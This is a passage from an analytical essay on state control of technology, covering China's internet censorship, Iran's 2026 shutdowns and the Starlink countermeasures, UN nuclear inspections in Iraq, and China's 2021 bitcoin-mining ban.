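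The government still allows the technology it polices. 38 North reports that phone imports have resumed and that the country has a new 4G network. The state has also taken over much of the private trade, selling grain through its own shops and centralising the supply of medicine. It can therefore import more goods from China without bringing back the traders who used to carry films in with their goods.

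## Internet filtering in China and shutdowns in Iran

North Korea keeps nearly everyone off the internet, so it has little internet use to police. China and Iran let their people online decades ago, and their shops, banks and government offices now depend on the network. China filters it and accepts that determined people will get past the filter. Iran also filters it, but in 2026 it twice cut off almost all internet traffic with the outside world, for about three weeks in January and for 87 days from the end of February.

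### How China filters

Nearly all data entering or leaving China passes through gateways run by a few state-owned carriers. The filtering equipment there, often called the Great Firewall, answers requests for a banned website's numerical address with a false one. If a banned site's name appears at the start of a connection, the equipment sends a forged message that closes it. It can also discard any data going to certain addresses. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes similar methods in Iran's everyday filter.

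This kind of filter blocks whatever is on a list and lets everything else through. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around it by encrypting a user's traffic and sending it through a computer abroad, which hides the traffic's real destination. China blocks many VPNs, but it cannot ban encrypted connections altogether because banks and foreign companies need them.

Private companies do most of the censoring within China. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 makes them check users' identities and remove banned material at their own expense, and regulators can fine or suspend a company that doesn't. In the first eleven months of 2021, regulators penalised Weibo, a large social media site, 44 times, with fines totalling 14.3 million yuan (about $2.2 million). Companies risk their licences if they delete too little, but may lose users to rivals if they delete too much. Researchers at the University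 of Toronto's Citizen Lab extracted lists of banned words from Chinese chat and game software and found little overlap between companies, which suggests that each company partly guesses what the government wants.

The Chinese state punishes few people, and it chooses those who reach many others. Under a 2013 rule, someone who posts a false and defamatory claim can go to prison for up to three years if 500 people repost it or 5,000 view it. Jailing a VPN seller can cut off thousands of customers, and in 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced one seller to five and a half years in prison. If the police pursue people who merely use a VPN, they usually give them a warning or a small fine.

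### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains in *Censored* (2018) why censorship can work even when people can get around it. She divides it into three methods. Fear is the threat of punishment, which works only if people know what the state forbids. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or harder to get, for example by removing a page from search results or requiring a VPN to open it. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people rarely come across what the state dislikes.

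The best evidence on flooding comes from leaked emails of a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used them in 2017 to identify 43,757 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary users. From these they estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year across China. Most of the posts praised the country or changed the subject, often when a protest seemed likely, and few argued with critics.

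According to Roberts, friction can be enough because most people have only a mild interest in politics, so a small inconvenience puts them off. They may not notice the censorship, since a slow page could have an innocent cause, and if they don't notice it, they don't get angry about it. Fear is more visible, so the state uses it mainly against journalists, activists and others whom friction would not stop.

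Friction also greatly affects how far a story spreads. A post, like a samizdat text, dies out once each reader brings in fewer than one new reader on average. Chinese censors only have to make sharing inconvenient to slow this spread, whereas the Soviet police had to frighten people out of retyping texts. If friction cuts the average number of new readers from 1.5 to 0.75, a post that starts with 100 readers will reach only about 400 in all.

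The method fails when many people suddenly care. In November 2022, protests spread to several large cities after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which was under a long Covid lockdown. People reposted videos faster than the censors could delete them, and many used VPNs to send them abroad. The government then combined all three methods, but it also abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

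### Posts, students and Instagram

In a 2013 article, King, Pan and Roberts studied which social media posts Chinese censors delete. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. The censors had removed about 13 percent, usually within a day. They often left up harsh criticism of leaders and policies, but tended to delete posts about protests and other events that might bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government.

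Deleted posts may differ from surviving ones in ways researchers cannot see, so the three then ran an experiment. They wrote about 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites, randomly varying whether a post concerned collective action and whether it favoured the government. Again, a post's subject affected whether it was censored much more than its opinion did. Both studies predate much of Xi Jinping's tightening of censorship, and criticising him personally is now far riskier than their results imply. But they show that the censors aimed to suppress plans to assemble rather than all dissent, and could let many critical opinions through.

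In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied demand for uncensored information through an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students free tools for bypassing the filter and used others as a comparison group. Nearly half of those with free access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, including with quizzes that paid small rewards for answers found there. These students kept reading such news after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and valued access more.

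This supports Roberts's account but also complicates it, because making VPNs free changed little, so price was not what kept most of these students away. They seem to have underestimated how much they would value the news until something prompted them to read it. Some may also have feared that someone was recording what they read. The students attended leading universities, and their education probably made them more interested in foreign news than most people, so indifference is likely to be at least as common elsewhere. The students also told their roommates little of what they learned.

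Suddenly blocking a popular service can motivate its users to get around censorship. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, while protesters occupied central Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, tracked users whose posts carried a location in mainland China. Roughly half of them stopped using Instagram, and the rest generally needed a VPN to continue. Many of those who stayed had shown little interest in politics, but the VPN also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and long-blocked Wikipedia pages. New Twitter accounts from China rose sharply, and Hobbs and Roberts estimated that the block led millions of people to obtain VPNs. The block still cut Instagram's audience, so it may have served its immediate purpose. A censor who wants to avoid driving people to VPNs does better to make a popular service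 gradually worse, or to block it before people depend on it.

### The Geedge documents

In September 2025, news organisations and human rights groups published findings from a large leak of documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, and MESA, a state research laboratory connected with it. Wired, Der Standard and Amnesty International were among the organisations that spent a year working on the material, according to heise online's *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries*.

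The documents describe a censorship system sold in parts. The main part is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom operators install on their networks and that can scan or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes add-on programs that let security agencies search for VPN users and write new blocking rules from the results. Researchers also found that the system can spy on individual users and insert malicious software into their traffic. The same equipment can therefore create friction by slowing a VPN and fear by identifying the person using it.

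Geedge has also worked in Xinjiang and Fujian, which suggests that China is adding provincial filters to the one at its border. A provincial filter can be stricter than the national one, and it harms the national economy less than applying the same restrictions across the country. Geedge's foreign customers include Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The campaign group Justice For Myanmar alleges that 13 telecom companies and partners helped the military government install the gateway in 26 data centres, covering some 33.4 million users, according to a summary of its analysis in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*.

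Internal documents are good evidence of what Geedge built and where it sent its equipment, but weaker evidence of how well the equipment works, since engineers and salespeople both have reasons to describe a product favorably. A government that buys the equipment also doesn't get China's large domestic companies, which delete posts at their own expense and give users less reason to use foreign services.

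### Iran cuts the network

Belson recounts in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* that Iranians protested in late December 2025 against inflation and the falling currency, and soon demanded a change of leadership. From 29 December the authorities slowed or cut connections in parts of Tehran and several provincial cities. At about 8 p.m. on 8 January, internet traffic across the country began to collapse, and by 10.15 p.m. it had almost stopped.

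The government could act this quickly because nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and in 2019 Iran cut its connections partly by withdrawing these announcements. In 2026 it left most of them in place and discarded the data at the gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that between 80 and 88 percent of Iran's address blocks stayed in global routing tables, so Iran's network would have looked almost normal to anyone monitoring only the announcements.

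Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also used daily scans that count computers answering from Iran. The number fell 98 percent, from about 935,000 before the shutdown to 19,000 by 24 January. Some of the remaining computers belonged to the state's main network, mobile operators and the gateway company. Some were not true exceptions to the shutdown, because their traffic ran through foreign networks and never reached the gateway.

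Sources disagree about when the January shutdown ended, since traffic returned briefly several times. Aceto and colleagues count ten days, to the first signs of recovery on 18 January. Cloudflare (2026), an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw a fuller recovery only from 27 January. Iran's record since 2019 shows how much further the state was now prepared to go:

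| Shutdown | Length | Method and effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Near-total blackout, partly by withdrawing routes |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Night-time cuts to mobile networks, roughly 100 hours in all |
| June 2025 | 1 to 2 weeks | Filtering at the gateway; foreign traffic down about 90% |
| January 2026 | 10 days to 3 weeks | Foreign traffic near zero; domestic services also cut at first |
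| February–May 2026 | 87 days | Foreign traffic well under 1% of earlier levels |

The last shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes. Scans in late March and early April found only 10,000 to 11,000 computers. When the government started restoring access on 26 May, traffic climbed to 40 percent of the year's peak, and Cloudflare traced 91.6 percent of web requests to Tehran.

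Neither shutdown gave Iran total control of the internet, since some foreign traffic always remained. But Iran's control, including its control over VPNs, was much closer to total than China's. A VPN needs an ordinary internet connection to reach a computer abroad, and Aceto and colleagues conclude that no tool relying on such a connection could work during the January blackout.

### The dead of January

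Iranian authorities reported more than 3,000 deaths in the January unrest and blamed "terrorist acts" organised by the United States and Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*. Human rights groups based abroad say security forces fired on protesters, and unconfirmed reports put the number of dead in the tens of thousands. The official figure is probably best treated as a minimum, because the government had good reason to understate the killing. The much higher figures may reflect real deaths that went undocumented or rumours that nobody could check. The shutdown made both more likely by keeping witnesses from sending out videos and comparing names.

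It is hard to know whether the shutdown helped end the protests, because the shooting and mass arrests happened at the same time. Cutting the network can even make protests grow. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that when Egypt shut down its internet in January 2011, people went into the streets to find out what was happening, and the protests spread from one central square to many neighbourhoods. Iran's government may have avoided this only because its forces were willing to kill far more people.

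### What a day offline costs

The usual estimate of the economic damage is about $37 million a day. In Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026), Simon Migliano, a researcher at PrivacyCo, put it at $37.4 million a day, and at more than $780 million for the full January blackout. He used COST, an online tool from the monitoring group NetBlocks. It uses economic data from sources such as the World Bank to estimate the output a country immediately loses when its digital economy goes offline, including online sales and remote work.

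NetBlocks later estimated that the first 48 days of the second shutdown cost about $1.8 billion (Iran International, *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit*, 2026). This total and the earlier one both work out at roughly $37.5 million a day, so the tool appears to use the same daily cost throughout. Real losses are unlikely to be so even. In the first few days, many customers only postpone their purchases, but by the eightieth day, firms have closed and their skilled workers have found other jobs or left the country. The economic journalist Arezoo Karimi thought the full damage could reach several times the direct losses. A freelance web developer told Iran International that his income had dropped to zero and he was selling his belongings to pay his debts.

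Official figures are similar. Sattar Hashemi, the communications minister, said the outages cost the digital economy about 5 trillion rials a day and the wider economy nearly 50 trillion. At 1.5 million rials to the dollar, close to the street rate in late January, these come to about $3 million and $33 million. The figure thus varies tenfold depending on which losses are counted. For the second shutdown, no estimate can cleanly separate losses caused by the lack of internet from those caused by the war, which also closed shops and damaged factories.

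If the daily figure is roughly right, 87 days of shutdown cost about $3.3 billion. Iran's annual output is perhaps $350 billion, so the direct loss would be around 1 percent of that. This is a lot for a poor country at war, but a government that believes it may fall will probably accept that loss.

### Keeping some people connected

The network that carries dissent also carries payments, trade and much of the state's surveillance. A Chinese police officer can ask a company who wrote a message or where a phone has been, but he learns much less if the phones stop working. Even so, after riots in Urumqi in July 2009, China cut most of the Xinjiang region off from the wider internet for about ten months. Xinjiang had about 22 million people and a small share of the national economy, and China has never done the same to Beijing or Shanghai.

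Iran tried to limit the damage from shutdowns by building the National Information Network, a domestic system that can keep banks, government offices and approved apps running while the country is cut off from the global internet. In the first phase of the shutdown that began on 8 January, the authorities cut off much of this network too, along with landlines and even the special SIM cards that exempt favoured users from filtering. They soon restored many domestic services. When they partly restored international access later in the month, they switched from blocking banned services to allowing only those on an approved list. The list included Google search, Gmail, ChatGPT and the main app stores, but traffic remained at about a quarter of its earlier level.

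A list of permitted services lets through much less unwanted traffic than a list of banned ones, because a new website or VPN stays blocked until somebody approves it. But it also stops many lawful activities, because no official can know every foreign service that a hospital or exporter needs. Iran has responded by approving individual users as well. In a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, businesspeople had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a promise not to misuse it, a process that made those who got access easy to monitor.

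Such privileges are unpopular. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reviewed 7,360 Iranian posts on X and found users asking why some institutions stayed online if security required a shutdown for everybody. Others accused the filtering agencies and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, of profiting from VPN sales. If true, this is a plain case of the enforcer problem, but the users gave no proof, and their estimates of the VPN market's size differed almost ninefold.

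Since the May reopening, Iran has relied more on friction. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported in June that connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. The government's spokeswoman has admitted that state bodies deliberately degrade connections, which she said protects against cyberattacks. In October the two main mobile operators raised prices by up to 40 percent. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) notes that the American organisation Freedom House now gives Iran 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom, alongside China and Myanmar. However, unlike most of Chen and Yang's students, Iranians know what they are missing, because they had used many of these foreign services for years before losing them.

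### Satellite terminals

Iran cannot use its gateway to block Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, because Starlink terminals send data directly to satellites. Civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since the protests of 2022, according to press reports that Aceto and colleagues cite. In January SpaceX let Iranians use the service for free.

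For a population of more than 90 million, 50,000 terminals is about one for every 1,800 people. Even if 15 people shared each terminal, only 0.8 percent of the population would have access. Satellite access was so scarce that people could not use it to restore normal communication or organise a national protest. They could still use it to get evidence out, since one connection is enough to send a video to foreign broadcasters, who can show it to millions.

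Iran responded to Starlink with jamming, searches and heavy penalties. From about 11 January, interference destroyed up to 80 percent of the data on some links, although terminals in other areas worked almost normally. UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026), citing Al Jazeera, reports sentences of six months to two years for having a terminal and up to five years for importing or distributing them. An added espionage charge can bring the death penalty. Officials use patrols and drones to look for the dishes, and raid places that sell them.

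Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, head of the state body overseeing the internet, later claimed that Iran was the first country to shut down Starlink deliberately for as long as it wanted. The evidence does not support so broad a claim, since Cybernews' *Iran claims it knocked Starlink offline, warns satellites are now military targets* quotes a Reuters report from 13 January that the service was still working in some places. Jamming a satellite link generally requires equipment fairly near the terminal, so a state can jam a city district more easily than a whole country, much as Soviet jammers worked better in cities than in the countryside.

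Other officials sound less confident. On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, the deputy communications minister, said Starlink could be the "final nail in the coffin" of Iran's control of cyberspace. Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran's internet-control playbook* (2026) also quotes his warning that "in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity". He also worried about newer satellites that can connect directly to ordinary mobile phones, which would leave the police no dish to find. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone in Iran used such a connection in January.

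Cutting the power would be a poor substitute for cutting the internet. It would stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and many of the state's own cameras and computers, while a terminal with a battery or generator would keep working. Digital Impact Lab reads Hakami's statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals. That seems likely, since no other official repeated the threat in the posts it reviewed.

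Satellite internet also depends on a foreign provider. SpaceX decides where its service works and who pays for it, and it could withdraw from Iran as easily as it waived its fees. Iranian officials see this dependence as a threat. *Starlink* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, calls the network a danger to Iran's sovereignty and claims that Israel has admitted smuggling terminals into the country during the unrest.

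## Nuclear inspections in Iraq

Smugglers could bring thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran because a factory abroad mass-produces them, but nobody sells the material for a nuclear bomb that way. After the Gulf War of early 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, foreign inspectors gained the right to search Iraq for this material and the means of making it. Their experience is the best evidence of what outsiders can learn about a technology with a physical chokepoint, and some proposals to inspect AI data centres borrow from it.

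### Why fissile material is hard to make

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the lighter form, uranium-235, but weapons usually need about 90 percent. The light and heavy forms are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by just over 1 percent, so separating them takes large plants, special equipment and years of work. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant that can handle extremely radioactive fuel.

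Knowledge of how to build a bomb spreads more easily than the means to build one. In 2003 Libya admitted that it had a complete set of drawings for a nuclear device, which had come from Pakistan. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who inspected Libya and twice helped direct the nuclear inspections in Iraq, notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Western intelligence had not known about the drawings. Even with them, Libya was far from having a bomb, because it had barely begun trying to enrich uranium.

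Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, cites a CIA estimate that Iraq, if free of sanctions and inspections, would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for one bomb. He thought it might need less than a year if it obtained the material abroad. Controlling this material therefore works only if other countries guard their stocks. It also works mainly before production is complete, because the finished product is easy to hide. The planned annual output of Iraq's first large plant, 15 kilograms, would fit in a one-litre carton.

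### A quarter of the site

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checked the declarations. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year and checked little more than a quarter of the site.

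In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha shortly before it was due to start. Iraq's leaders then decided to enrich uranium in secret. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the enrichment programme, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. He was probably exaggerating, since Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment. But the bombing did move the work from a reactor that foreigners could watch to buildings they never entered.

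According to Albright, Iraq pursued at least five enrichment methods and spent more than $1 billion on them. The most advanced used large electromagnets, an approach the United States had developed during the Second World War and then largely declassified. Export controls did not cover its main equipment. Iraq also worked on gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, with extensive help from German experts and businessmen.

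In 1988 Iraq formally decided to build a nuclear weapon and aimed to have one by the summer of 1991. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, was at least a year behind schedule, and Iraq had produced no fissile material itself. The difficulty of producing it had held Iraq back for nearly a decade, during which inspectors did not notice the program.

Iraq's leaders then ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months from the enriched uranium in their reactor fuel. The IAEA was already checking this fuel, but only about every six months. The work was several months behind schedule when coalition bombing stopped it in January 1991.

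Some governments knew more than the inspectors. Western intelligence agencies had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years, and European newspapers had written about them. Coalition aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the war because the United States suspected nuclear work there. The plant was a major undeclared source of uranium, and Kelley says the IAEA had not known this. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames the agency's ignorance on an assumption that countries which signed the treaty would keep their word. Baute headed the IAEA's Iraq office, so he had some reason to spread the blame, but the agency's rules did reflect that assumption.

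### The trucks at the back gate

In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq first replied that it had no weapons-usable material. In May a team of 35 inspectors found Tuwaitha in ruins and the suspect buildings stripped of equipment. In one area, someone had done further damage to buildings after the bombing and scattered debris brought from elsewhere. Iraq said that Tarmiya made transformers, but the site had a far larger electricity supply than that work needed.

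Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the team had left. Experts concluded that the discs were magnets for enriching uranium. A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors then went to another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

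On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September, inspectors seized papers from two office buildings in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for three days and nights. The inspectors left with a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon.

The inspectors saw for themselves that something was wrong, but they relied on photographs and tips from governments to know where to look. Kelley thinks the IAEA's team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants on its own.

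### Staff and explosives

Inspectors could go anywhere, question anyone and bring any equipment, and Iraq had no say over their nationality. Kelley writes that no nuclear inspectors had held such rights since those in Germany in 1945. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and an IAEA Action Team handled the nuclear work.

The Action Team began with a leader, three professionals and two clerks, and borrowed its other inspectors. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field from 1991 to 1995, an average of fewer than two people in Iraq at a time. The estimate excludes drivers, medics, translators and analysts. By comparison, the Stasi had 91,015 employees in a country with a smaller population than Iraq's. The inspectors could manage with so few people because they were looking for large plants and had help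 from governments with spy planes and satellites.

The Action Team needed until early 1994 to finish most of the job, which UNSCOM had thought might take 90 days. Workers poured concrete into laboratory equipment and blew up the main buildings. A UN document describes how 78 assemblies of unused Soviet reactor fuel were flown out. The used fuel took longer, partly because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing it.

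The inspectors feared that their mandate might end early, so they destroyed some equipment before studying it. When they later asked about a building they had demolished, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had blown it up. Iraq had also secretly destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991, which Baute regards as its most damaging act of concealment. As a result, inspectors later had to dig in the desert to count the remains of things Iraq said it no longer had.

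From August 1994 the Action Team stayed in Baghdad permanently. It kept a list of machine tools across the country and regularly checked their serial numbers. Kelley recalls a comfortable relationship with the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, since each organisation owed its existence to the other. This was a mild version of the enforcer problem, because both sides could show a little progress and keep their jobs.

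### What defectors knew

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk and handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. Inspectors also learned of the crash programme. When UNSCOM officials came to interview Kamel, he told them to send their interpreter away because the man worked for him.

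Four years of searching had therefore missed a great deal, although Baute maintains that inspectors had broadly uncovered the programme before 1995. They had found the plants, which are hard to move, but missed papers and materials that fit in a storeroom. They never found the documents and few components that Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge programme, had buried in his garden. He gave them to the Americans in 2003. With these, Iraq could have resumed the work sooner, but it would still have had to build a plant.

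Other informants wasted the inspectors' time or misled governments. Reports of a reactor beneath a housing complex led French military divers to search the Tigris for its cooling pipes, but they found nothing. Another source claimed that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in unspecified graveyards. The inspectors refused to dig up graveyards, and critics cited this as proof of timidity. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who left Iraq in 1994, told Western intelligence that the weapons programmes were still active, which proved false.

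### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that accurate checks of declared sites could miss an entire programme elsewhere. In 1993 the IAEA began work on stronger rules, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplement to each country's inspection agreement. A country that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to an IAEA fact sheet, inspectors may also enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of nuclear material.

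Experts disagreed about whether the IAEA needed new powers. According to NTI, an American nuclear-security group, some thought the existing right to demand "special inspections" was enough. But the agency has hardly ever used that right. Romania invited such an inspection in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

Baute believes that with the Protocol's powers, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible for Tuwaitha but less so for Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared as a nuclear site. The Protocol is also voluntary, so Iraq could have declined to sign it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the Protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 countries with full inspection agreements. The IAEA was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them.

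The system also remains centred on nuclear material. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for Libya out of ordinary metal, and the IAEA missed it because no uranium was involved.

### Proving that nothing was there

The nuclear inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Kelley writes that Iraq threw them out because of the bombing, but an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, says they withdrew beforehand. Iraq then kept them out until 2002. It had some reason for distrust, since UNSCOM had let certain missile inspectors plant sensors unrelated to their mission.

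Without inspectors, governments had satellite pictures, purchase records and defectors' stories, none of which could settle whether Iraq was enriching uranium. Iran presents a similar difficulty today. An IAEA (2026) report describes the agency seeking access to bombed facilities before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the agency has lost track of material it used to check.

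Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and investigated specific accusations. The American government said Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but a Baghdad trading company opened its files, which showed the tubes matched the casings of an Italian rocket. Some suspicious magnets turned out to be for loudspeakers. At other companies, a French-led team copied entire computer drives and gave the Iraqis a sealed duplicate of each, so that either side could detect tampering.

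By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made 247 inspections at 147 sites. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. He also asked for more time, but the invasion began within two weeks.

How much an inspection that finds nothing should reassure a government depends on what the government believed beforehand. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a secret programme, and that inspectors would find one 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, it should lower its estimate to about 17 percent. A government that starts at 95 percent should still be 79 percent sure. If it also thinks Iraq would hide a programme so well that inspectors would find it only 30 percent of the time, it should remain 93 percent sure.

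Iraq lied in 1991 and hid documents, so governments had good reason to start with a high estimate, but the American government should have lowered it by 2002. Kelley says its new analysts often recycled suspicions that inspectors had resolved ten years earlier. The inspectors' successes were also little known, and Baute admits his agency publicised them badly. The inspectors' own mistakes also hurt their credibility, because contaminated samples had led to false accusations against Iraq.

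After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more than 1,200 American and British experts. In October 2004 its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had steadily decayed. But even with the country under occupation, the group could not prove that no banned weapons remained. RFE/RL quotes Duelfer as saying that he could not "definitively answer some questions about possible retained stocks", though he believed there were none.

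In 2014 some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul, two years after the IAEA had concluded, by Kelley's account, that Iraq had none. The inspectors had failed to achieve total control, but Iraq could not have made a bomb from this material without an enrichment plant.

A common explanation for the distrust is that Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies to think he might have banned weapons. Kelley rejects this because Iraqi officials worked hard in 2002 and 2003 to show that they had no nuclear programme. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Kelley and the Survey Group may both be right. If the Survey Group was right, sanctions and inspections were still restraining Saddam.

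### Sanctions and war

The UN imposed trade sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 because it had invaded Kuwait. The search for weapons helped to prolong them, since Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition for lifting them. A 1999 survey suggested that about half a million more young children had died than earlier trends implied. Later surveys found no such rise in child mortality, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the figures. The sanctions nevertheless impoverished much of the population.

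Iraq bears much of the blame for the first years, when it hid its programmes. The case for blaming the United States is stronger for the years after that. In 1997 the US secretary of state said that disarmament alone would not be enough to end the sanctions, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. Kelley adds that American officials pressed the Action Team to keep declaring "unsettled issues", and chose minor ones that were unlikely to be resolved. However, Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, so doubts about its nuclear programme were never the only obstacle.

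The war that began in March 2003 did far more harm. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, has documented more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by 2011. People who think inspections could have prevented the war point out that they were going well. *UN Inspections in Iraq*, a progress report from January 2003, argued that they were already achieving Iraq's disarmament. A sceptical article, *Canaries in the Cooling Tower*, replies that even the most intrusive inspections ever attempted had left the extent of Iraq's weapons unknown. This was a fair criticism of the inspections in the 1990s, but the inspectors of 2003 were right about Iraq's nuclear programme.

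The four years without inspections probably made the public case for war easier to believe, but better inspections are less likely to have prevented the war. The American government also accused Iraq of links to terrorism, and the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* claimed in October 2002 that every key part of Iraq's biological weapons programme was active. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, ElBaradei recalls an Iraqi official telling him that war was "a done deal" whatever Iraq did, which ElBaradei did not believe at the time. The United States might have lost some allies if inspections had continued for a few more months, but there is little sign that its leaders would have accepted any finding that left Saddam Hussein in power.

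## China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a surveillance state policing computing hardware within its own borders. Heavy electricity use can reveal mining, as it helped to reveal Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Most of the prohibited machines run on electricity from state companies and send their results over a network the state controls. Yet five years after the ban, China still hosts about an eighth of the world's bitcoin mining.

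### What miners do

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and miners compete to add each new batch of payments to it. A miner's machine tries one number after another until a calculation gives a result below a set threshold. The first miner to succeed receives new bitcoins, which happens about every ten minutes on average. The number of guesses a miner makes per second is called the hashrate, and miners with a higher hashrate win more often. A terahash is a trillion guesses, and an exahash is a million terahashes.

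The machines are built for this calculation and are useless for almost anything else. Each draws about as much power as two electric heaters, day and night, so miners look for the cheapest electricity. They don't need local customers, because they earn bitcoins that they can sell abroad. To stop mining, a government has to find the machines or cut off their power.

### The orders of 2021

Some Chinese local governments had welcomed miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity, especially in Sichuan, which has abundant hydropower. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown. Inner Mongolia opened a platform for the public to report mines, then proposed tough penalties for companies involved, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). In June, Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off all mines within days. The province also told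 local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). A former miner recalled working groups checking that operators had switched off their machines and taken them away.

In September, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and ten other central bodies prohibited new mines nationwide and told provinces to close existing ones in stages. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) lists the official reasons as mining's high energy use, high carbon emissions and small contribution to the economy. The central bank's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* added financial reasons, including fraud, money laundering and illegal fundraising.

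The planners held provincial governments responsible for the results and left cities and counties to do the work. They also included the ban on new mines in their assessments of how well local governments saved energy, which gave officials a career reason to enforce it. Power companies were forbidden to supply miners, and nobody was allowed to give new projects financial support. Chinese courts refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose partner kept the machines or the profits had no legal remedy.

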